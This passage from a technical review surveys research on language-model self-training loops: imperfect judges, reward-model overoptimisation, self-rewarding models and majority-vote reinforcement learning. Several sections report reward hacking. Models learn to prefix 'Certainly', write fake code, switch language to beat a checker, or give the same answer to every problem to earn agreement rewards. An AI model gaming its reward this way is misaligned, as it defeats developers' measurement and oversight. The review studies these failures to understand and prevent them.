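Newer work complicates those 2024 trivia results. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. They tested whether each model could state a fact when asked, and whether it could accept the true version and reject a false one.

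In every model, recognition came before recall. For part of the training, a model could judge statements about a fact well above chance but almost never produced the fact itself. This gap usually closed with more training, but it never did in the smallest Phi-4 model. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined much less.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither recall nor recognise the result. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with the most coverage they could also recall it. They never reached that last stage for lottery numbers.

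So a factual gap exists, but a self-training loop may not be able to use much of it. Davidson and colleagues mainly gave models true or false statements that someone else had supplied. In a loop, the model has to reject its own wrong guesses, which it made because it found them likely. When a model can recognise a fact but almost never recall it, sampling rarely produces the right answer for the judge to keep. A list of candidate answers from outside would help, but then the loop would no longer be closed.

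In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues produced a blind spot directly by changing the answer to a fact and training models on the new version. The models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct alongside the new one. This does no harm in a loop unless the model writes the old answer, which the judge would then accept.

### Optimising against a fixed judge

The rise and fall in the invented example also appears in well-known experiments on reward models, which are models that score answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model gets better at earning high scores from a fixed judge. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those as the judges.

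They measured how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions over answers. (The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ.) They then fitted curves to the true score. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the curve was

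true score = d · (α − β·d)

and for reinforcement learning it was

true score = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α measures how much the judge helps at first, and β measures how quickly its errors catch up. Both depend on the judge, and larger judges allowed higher peaks.

The curve for best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The gain disappears at d = 4, which would require choosing from about 24 million. Reinforcement learning peaks at log d = α/β − 1. The judge stays the same along both curves, but its score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall, so a developer who watches only that score won't know when to stop.

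These curves are empirical fits from one setup, and the "truth" they were measured against was itself a reward model. They do not predict where a modern reasoning model will peak. They also apply to a judge that stays fixed, whereas some loops retrain the judge during training.

A newer experiment shows the same pattern in programming. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using another model as the judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. They measured real performance by running the tests and scoring each program by the share it passed. The untrained model averaged 0.487, and training on the real test results raised this to a peak of 0.900. With a 30-billion-parameter judge the peak was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it was 0.704, and the score then fell to 0.652 while the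 judge's own ratings kept rising. Even the weak judge left the model better than it started, and stopping early would have kept more of the gain. However, each judge had only one training run, and the comparison doesn't show which of the differences between the judges mattered.

### Random errors and the point where learning reverses

A judge's errors do less damage if they are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is right and not on what it says. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens in reinforcement learning of the kind that DeepSeek used, where each answer's reward counts relative to its group. As before, let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. The key quantity is Youden's index:

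J = a − b

On average, a right answer gets a higher advantage than a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers q then changes over time as

dq/dt = −η · (J/σ) · q²(1 − q)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. This is the same condition as for a positive gap. As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, and with J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as long. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and saw accuracy rise with positive J and fall with negative J, as predicted.

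The threshold therefore cannot be a fixed accuracy for the judge. Suppose only 10% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 5% of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 85% of the time because it rejects nearly all the answers and most are wrong, but J is −0.01, so training would make the model worse. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than when it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those figures come from one set of tasks and could be very different for another mix of right and wrong answers.

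Plesner and colleagues tested random errors by reversing all the test results for a group of answers with a set probability. When they reversed 20% of groups, performance was within one point of what training on correct results achieved, though the uncertainty allows a loss of almost three points. The loss was about two points at 30%, and performance dropped sharply at 40% and above. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in it, so with a probability r of reversal, the average learning signal is 1 − 2r times its normal size. It is 60% of normal at 20% and zero at 50%.

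The same amount of noise does more harm when it affects individual answers than when it affects whole groups. Reversing all the results for 10% of individual answers lowered the peak score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. A mistake about one answer changes how it ranks against the others in its group, and the model learns from that ranking.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They also report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was about 15 or 16% with noise at J = 0.3 and 20.8% without noise. Slower learning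 means lower accuracy if training stops on schedule, so in practice a model trained with noise may never reach the same final result as one trained without it, as the theory predicts it would.

### Errors that a model can learn to produce

By Youden's index (J), the usual checkers for mathematics would be good enough to support learning if their errors were random. According to Gupta and Joshi, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J = 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives J = 0.50.

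But the judge's errors are not random, and J can change during training. In the invented example with the 90% acceptance rate, J falls from 0.45 to −0.1 as the detectable errors disappear and the judge accepts a growing share of the wrong answers that remain. Rad and colleagues allow for this by treating their equation as describing the direction of learning at one moment.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built consistent errors into a checker for arithmetic with decimals. Their models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. Checkers that rejected right answers caused little lasting damage. Even one that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen3-1.7B got past it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B by adding repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

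Accepting wrong answers was much worse, and how much worse depended on which wrong answers the checker accepted. In one run it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled well below the level reached with a correct checker. In another run the word was "python". The model began to write what looked like code, followed by made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. For OLMo3-7B, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with a correct checker.

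The checker still accepted every right answer, and equal acceptance produced only a plateau in the invented example. The outcome differed here because training changes habits that the model uses on many questions. Writing "python" earned a reward every time, while careful arithmetic earned one only when the result was right, so the pretend code became more common. Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how common a habit is at the start and how often answers with that habit are usually right. A common habit that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, and one that goes with right answers leads to a plateau. Rare habits that go with wrong answers tend to disappear before they matter.

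The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to the results. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value. After about 50 steps it was accepting almost everything, so there were no differences left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range to cover only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model's answers consistently to one side.

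Similar failures happen without anyone planting an error. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language-model judge that tended to approve standard opening phrases. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Incomplete unit tests seem less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the errors of a real test suite for Python problems. The wrong programs that pass it look like real attempts, with no obvious trick for a model to learn and repeat. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by about eight points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and that the problem did not grow over 800 steps. The errors mainly made the reward a less accurate measure of the model's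 ability. A suite that a model could satisfy with one trick could do more harm.

Correcting for known error rates works for only some of these errors. Cai and colleagues adjust the training update for how often a checker wrongly accepts or rejects answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, one version needs only the rate of false rejections, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small second judge. This version raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the checker rejected answers because of their format. But in another study, where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, correction failed even with the true error rates, because an average rate does not show which answers the judge got wrong.

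Occasional access to a correct checker is more promising. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. Most of this evidence comes from small models on mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Other models may need a correct checker more or less often.

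### How many human labels a judge can replace

A judge with blind spots isn't enough on its own to tell whether a model in a self-improvement loop is getting better. A common compromise is to have people label a few answers, have the judge label many, and use the human labels to correct the judge's bias. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

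The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of verdicts from the judge, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to

(labels needed without the judge) × (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Measuring its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 human labels. If the judge is also right 90% of the time, the best case is that all its mistakes are rejections of right answers. Then ρ² is 0.44 and 500 labels are enough. If half its mistakes are acceptances of wrong answers, ρ² is 0.20 and about 720 labels are needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also found that the savings in real evaluations were smaller than the theoretical maximum.

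The theorem does not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model, but such a judge may still save few human labels. In the invented example with the ceiling of 89%, the judge correctly judges 71% of the starting model's answers. The starting model's accuracy is 40%, and the judge would save about 20% of the human labels. After four rounds, the model's accuracy is 87% and the judge would save less than 1%, because it cannot tell nearly all of the remaining errors from right answers.

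## Judges that are trained along with the model

If a judge improved along with the model, its blind spots might limit the model less and less. But the judge needs feedback to improve too. Feedback from the model is likely to have the same blind spots as the model, and if the feedback comes from people or an answer key, the system is no longer improving without outside help.

### A model that scores its own answers

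In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write answers to everyday instructions and to score them. Because the same weights did both jobs, training on the answers could also change the scoring.

They began with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked the answers. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 top-ranked answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They made the judging examples by having an early version of the model score answers that people had ranked, then keeping the scores that agreed with the human ranking.

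Each round of self-training then had four steps:

1. A separate model with fixed weights, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new instructions in the style of existing ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each instruction.
3. It scored each answer three times out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the loop averaged the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a preference pair, unless they tied.

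Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the good answers alone did not help. The first round added 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. (Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on human data.)

They measured the model's judging by how often it ranked two answers in the same order as people did. To measure the quality of its answers, they had GPT-4 compare them with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

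| Stage | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 65.1% | not given |
| Fine-tuned on human answers and judging examples | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one self-trained round | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two self-trained rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-trained rounds together added 3.0. Agreement rose in those rounds even though the new training pairs contained no examples of judging. But the test has only a few hundred pairs of answers, so a rise of one or two points per round could be chance. The experiments include no run with a frozen judge, so they don't show how much of the rise in wins came from better judging.

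Some of the rise may not reflect better answers. The average answer more than doubled in length, and automatic graders tend to favour long answers. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

A good deal of outside information entered this loop besides the human rankings and the instructions. Claude 2, a different company's model, compared successive versions during training to decide when to stop. The scoring rubric mattered too. With another rubric, the model fine-tuned only on human answers agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs instead of 65.1%. (*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a related loop, but there the reward is the model's own log-probability, which makes it a form of sharpening.)

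### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, argues that such loops saturate quickly because they train the model to answer but not to judge. The researchers gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares its own judgments and picks the more accurate one.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier work. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 instructions and judged every answer 11 times. For each instruction, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and the best and worst judgments became a preference pair for DPO. The researchers also counteracted the bias towards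 length by preferring the shortest of the answers with similarly high scores.

For comparison, they ran the same loop without the meta-judge. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length:

| Round | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

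The meta-judge seems to help, but the last row makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the two runs were less than a point apart after the third round. The large difference appears in round 4, when both runs trained only on answers and used different settings for the length correction. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each plus or minus about two points.

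Direct tests of the judge gave similar results. On 170 pairs of answers, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model and 53.0% for the run without a meta-judge. When each judge instead picked its own best and worst answers for GPT-4 to compare, both runs ended at about 64.5% agreement. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

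The meta-judge developed two biases. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones. The researchers say the bias towards the first position hindered further improvement in the third round.

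An extra level of judging can correct careless mistakes, but it uses the same weights as the judge. In the earlier example of undetectable errors, a meta-judge that can't recognise an error has no basis for preferring the judgment that happened to catch it. Self-judging loops may also stop improving the model quickly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that a Llama-3-8B model that judged its own answers won 20.3% of comparisons after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The loop reused the same instructions in every round, which may have contributed to the drop.

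### Training the judge with a reference solution

Newer systems give the judge something more reliable to learn from. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from the observation that a model often can't find the flaw in a wrong solution, but can when given a correct solution to compare it with.

One method trains a judge by running the same model with two prompts. The teacher prompt contains the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution. The student prompt contains only the problem and the attempt, so the trained judge can work without a reference. Training moves the student's verdicts and written comments towards the teacher's, and a second reward favours verdicts that match the answer key.

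Wu and Raghunathan first tested this judge without changing the model that writes the solutions. Qwen3-8B attempted a mathematics problem, the judge commented, and the model revised its solution up to 20 times. On problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at least once but in fewer than a fifth of its unaided attempts, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. A judge with 4 billion parameters reached 26.4% after the same training, so a judge does not have to be as large as the model it assesses.

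Better comments accounted for part of this gain. When the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts with correct ones, comments from an untrained judge raised accuracy by 5.2 points over only stating that the solution was wrong. Comments from the trained judge added another 3.2 points. Training a judge only to give correct verdicts helped very little.

Wu and Raghunathan's main result is a 30% relative gain in accuracy beyond the point where ordinary training had stopped helping. They first trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning against an answer key until its accuracy stopped rising, then continued training it inside the revision loop. The trained judge, now frozen, supplied comments, and the answer key still decided the reward. On the same kind of hard problem, the model's first-attempt accuracy without the judge rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, or 11 percentage points. The same number of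 additional steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

The model could therefore learn more from that answer key than it had learned by the plateau. When every first attempt fails, comments can still lead the model to a correct revision that earns a reward, which may be why learning started again.

Training the judge accounts for only part of the improvement, though. In another run, the model commented on its own solutions without any judge training or reference solutions. First-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, averaged over the hard problems and a harder group that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts. With the trained judge, it reached 31.2%. So 6.1 of the 7.5 points came from practice at revising, and the trained judge added 1.4. After 20 revisions the gap was larger, with 43.3% for the trained judge and 39.4% without it. Both runs used the answer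 key for rewards. Wu and Raghunathan trained the model in the loop only once and did not then retrain the judge on the better model's mistakes, so it is unknown whether the model and judge could keep improving each other.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how learning to solve problems affects a model's ability to judge its own solutions, and vice versa, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 1,000 steps, either to solve mathematics problems or only to label their own solutions right or wrong. In both cases, they used an answer key to determine the rewards. To train the models to judge, they used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and dropped problems on which every attempt had failed.

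| Model size | Accuracy after practice at solving | Accuracy after practice at judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

On average across six mathematics tests, training models to judge solutions improved their solving about as much as training them to solve did. After training in judging, the largest model used a quarter as many tokens per solution.

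Practice at solving improved judging less reliably than the reverse. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy in judging another model's solutions changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points after practice at solving, and by +16.7, +5.9 and +5.0 points after practice at judging. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging. That fits the two smaller models better than the largest, which gained almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging.

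They therefore tried training the model to judge before training it to solve, and also tried switching periodically between the two. They report that both methods work better than training on solving alone. The results are less encouraging for loops without an answer key, because a model that only practises answering may produce answers that are harder to judge without improving at judging them.

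### Judges trained on deliberate mistakes

Researchers can also get labels for a judge without an answer key. If a model takes a description of a photograph and changes the number of people or the colour of a car, the altered version is probably worse, so nobody has to check which one is better.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train judges of answers about images. The model, Llama-3.2-11B, wrote descriptions and then versions with deliberate errors. For questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues paired the majority answer with a random alternative, and kept the pair only if at least five samples agreed on the majority answer. The judge then compared the two answers in both orders. If it chose the expected one both times, they fine-tuned it on its own reasoning.

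Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such judges, started at 38.3% and was 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and 53.8% after the four successive rounds. (The paper's abstract gives the final figure as 51%.) On a second benchmark it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%, and on that benchmark's safety questions it stayed close to 32%. The gains levelled off after the fourth round.

The training data contained no human preference labels, but the images and questions came from a public dataset. The researchers also used scores on the benchmarks, which contain human judgments, to decide when to stop. They trained only a judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that learned from that judge would improve.

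Training on deliberate mistakes teaches a judge to notice errors that the model can make on request, but it probably doesn't fix the judge's worst blind spots. If the model accidentally miscounts the people in a photograph, both versions may contain the wrong count, and the judge won't learn to spot the error by comparing them. Common mistakes in the short answers are worse, because the judge learns to prefer them.

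*Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates a judge without training any weights. The judge is a program that combines scores on separate criteria, such as whether an answer leaves out required content or makes unsupported claims. The researchers test each candidate program on pairs of answers, one of which has a deliberate flaw, and choose the program that does best on its worst category. As the model completes tasks, the system proposes new criteria and tests them on the same pairs. The system finds its first criteria using a larger model's answers, which bring in outside information.

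With this judge guiding one revision per answer, graders preferred Qwen3-8B's answers to its direct ones 59% of the time. Most of the gain came from the revision itself, and updating the judge added a smaller amount. The paper includes a simple result that helps explain why better judging may not change much. Suppose a judge chooses between two drafts, exactly one of the two is adequate on a share q of tasks, and the judge picks the adequate one with probability s. Replacing it with a judge that picks correctly with probability s′ raises the share of adequate answers by

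gain = q · (s′ − s)

If q is 20% and the judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the share of adequate answers rises by only 2 percentage points. If the two drafts are always both good or both bad, q is zero and no judge can help.

### A vote that changes with the model

A vote among a model's samples is also a judge that changes as the model learns, although nobody trains it separately. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such a vote for reinforcement learning on the test questions, without their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the solutions and rewards those that match the label, and the updated model writes the solutions for the next vote.

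Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly from 29.1% to 27.7%. Its accuracy curve on MATH-500 stayed close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

At the start, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all samples. Most of the other samples were wrong and correctly got no reward, even when the answer chosen by the vote was also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and cite it as one reason the method works.

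That explanation is incomplete. When the label is wrong, only wrong solutions are rewarded. Youden's index is then negative for that question, so training on it still pushes the model in the wrong direction. Scattered answers may limit the damage, but the improvement has to come from questions where the vote is right and from what the model learns on them that carries over to other questions.

There is evidence that it does carry over. In the sharpening example, accuracy could never exceed the share of questions on which the starting model's most likely answer was right. The equivalent limit here is the accuracy of the starting model's vote. Zuo and colleagues found that, after training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a set of American competition problems was more than 20 points above that limit. Training must therefore have changed the vote on some questions from wrong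 to right.

It is less clear that the model became better at mathematics. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36.3% of the medium ones. During training, its average solution to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. A model that does worse on easier problems may be failing them because its solutions are too long or don't give a final answer in the right form. Correcting that would raise its score a lot without teaching it new mathematics.

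### How voting collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested the same kind of reward on separate training problems and measured accuracy on three competitions outside the training data. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on MATH or on old AIME problems reached about the same peak accuracy as training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy from training with correct answers, and then fell sharply. Accuracy also collapsed when the researchers trained on the MATH problems for more than two passes.

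As accuracy fell, the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, which depends only on whether the model's samples agree. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had been trained on science questions for 846 steps. It correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It received full reward because all its samples agreed on 0.

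*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on any one question, this reward acts like sharpening and drives the most common answer's probability towards 1. That alone would leave accuracy near the level of the vote. The collapse is worse because the model learns a habit that earns the reward on every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests that its own runs on the 30 test problems of AIME 2024 didn't collapse because there were so few problems. The model soon settles on one answer to each, all the rewards become equal, and learning stops. With a steady supply of new problems, the reward keeps reinforcing any shortcut that produces agreement.

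The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls, which requires some problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a point close to the peak. Another remedy is to take the vote once, from the starting model, and keep those labels throughout. This made training much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the changing vote. In that experiment, letting the judge change with the model added risk for little benefit. Zuo and colleagues attribute some of their gains to the vote improving during training, but they trained repeatedly on the test questions, so both findings could be right.

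A third remedy needs no correct answers. The researchers trained only on the one-third of DAPO problems where the starting model's samples agreed most. The model kept improving through three passes over this easier set, and became about as accurate as a model trained the ordinary way, with correct answers, on all of DAPO. But this selection also removes many of the problems from which the model had the most to learn.

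Later work changes how the vote determines rewards. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards every answer except the winner, including correct ones. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong to stop the model from considering them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question. In its experiments on three Qwen models, the accuracy of an ordinary vote fell sharply during training, while votes under the new method stayed stable. None of these methods can expose a mistake that the model makes confidently under every wording.

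Researchers still lack a good account of when voting is safe. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework predicts when the labels are reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the candidate answers with an outside tool, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. If the check is sound, it can correct errors that every sample shares, but the correction comes from outside the model.

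## Why gains shrink from round to round

Most self-training loops improve a model a good deal in the first round or two and hardly at all after the fifth. Researchers call this slowdown saturation. Developers can remove some of its possible causes by changing how the loop samples and selects answers, but removing others requires information from outside the loop.

### The gap over repeated rounds

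Song and colleagues ran a self-improvement loop without an answer key on GSM8K, using four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote solutions, briefly assessed in writing whether each was correct, and trained on the ones it approved. At the start, this selection raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.1 points, a gain called the generation-verification gap. After two or three rounds, the gap was close to zero, and the larger models reached that point about as quickly as the smaller ones. On MATH, this took four rounds.

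Part of the first round's gain came from better formatting rather than better answers. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 53.2%, and the solutions it approved were 57.2% correct. A model that copied those solutions perfectly should score 57.2%, but this one scored higher, and so did the 14-billion-parameter model. Song and colleagues attribute the excess to correct answers that, before training, were not in the form the benchmark's strict scoring requires. One round of training fixed this, which inflated the first gain and makes the later slowdown look sharper.

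The judging method also affects how long a loop keeps producing gains. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged each solution only by giving a probability that it was correct, the gap disappeared after a single round. This method immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, leaving little for a second round to change, whereas judging with written reasoning raised accuracy slightly on most questions.

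### Two ways for the gap to close

The earlier formula for accuracy after filtering helps explain this. For a single question, with p the share of right answers and a and b the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong ones, subtracting p from the accuracy among accepted answers gives

gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The gain is zero when a equals b. It is also zero when p is 0 or 1, because the answers are then all wrong or all right. With a = 80% and b = 30%, selection adds about 23 points on a question that the model gets right half the time. It adds 1.6 points when p is 1% and 0.6 points when p is 99%. So the gap can close even if the judge stays just as good and the model still gets many questions wrong.

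Pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, can reveal this. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, and after several rounds those rates are 95% and 1%. Average pass@1 has risen from 40% to 48%, but average pass@10 has fallen from 95% to 55%. Song and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k likewise rose over successive rounds for small k and fell for large k. The model had become more reliable on some questions and had almost stopped answering others correctly.

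### An equation for the slowdown

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the whole curve with a pair of equations. They measured a model's uncertainty about an answer as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer, and treated lower uncertainty as greater ability. U_s is the average uncertainty of ordinary answers, and U_v is the average for selected answers. To select an answer, the loop samples 16, discards those the model scores badly, and keeps the one with the highest probability per token. The solver-verifier gap is G = U_s − U_v.

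The equations assume that the gap drives both kinds of improvement:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts passes through the training questions, and α is larger than β, so ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for G alone, and its solution is exponential decay:

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α − β)t)

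where G₀ is the starting gap. The gap shrinks towards b/k, which may be above zero. The uncertainty of ordinary answers falls along a curve of the same shape, towards the limit

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − [α / (α − β)] · (G₀ − b/k)

In an invented example, U_s starts at 30 and U_v at 20, b/k is 2, and β is a third of α. The gap between U_s and U_v starts 8 above b/k, so U_s falls by 1.5 × 8 = 12 in total, to a limit of 18. If the gap's excess over b/k halves with every pass, U_s goes from 30 to 24, 21 and 19.5, and each gain is half the one before. If U_v never improved (β = 0), U_s would fall by only 8, to 22. In this model, selected answers that improve during training lower the limit on uncertainty but do not remove it.

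The exponential shape follows from assuming that the speed of improvement depends linearly on the gap, and nobody has derived the equations from how neural networks learn. Sun and colleagues support the assumption by plotting speed against gap. They then fitted exponential curves to ten passes of training. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty on MATH and GSM8K. Many curves that fall and level off would fit such data well, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They suggest using the first few passes to estimate how long to train. However, they report no test in which a curve fitted to early passes predicted later ones, so how well the equations forecast the slowdown is unknown.

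The fitted constants also seem to be specific to each model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, α was 146.3 after pretraining and basic fine-tuning, but 16.0 for a version that had also gone through extra mathematics training and reinforcement learning. If the constants did not change between models, the equations would imply that a model that starts out worse can end up better. In the example, raising the starting U_s from 30 to 34, with U_v still at 20, lowers the final value from 18 to 16.

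A more serious problem is that the limit applies to uncertainty, not accuracy. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, but on MATH, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini became less accurate after several passes even though their uncertainty fell. Sun and colleagues suspect the models were learning wrong answers they already gave with confidence. This failure is expected from sharpening when a model's most likely answer is wrong, and it cannot be detected from the uncertainty curve.

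### When the judge can no longer help

In the earlier example of undetectable errors, the loop stopped at 89% because the judge accepted the remaining errors as often as it accepted right answers. More rounds with the same judge cannot remove those errors unless practice on other questions happens to do so. This is close to a fundamental limit for a closed loop. A loop that can use outside information can pass it, but the experiments suggest that the benefit varies a lot.

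Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. These are the accuracies on the training questions, averaged over three schedules for adding the outside answers:

| Model and questions | Start | Self-training only | With outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
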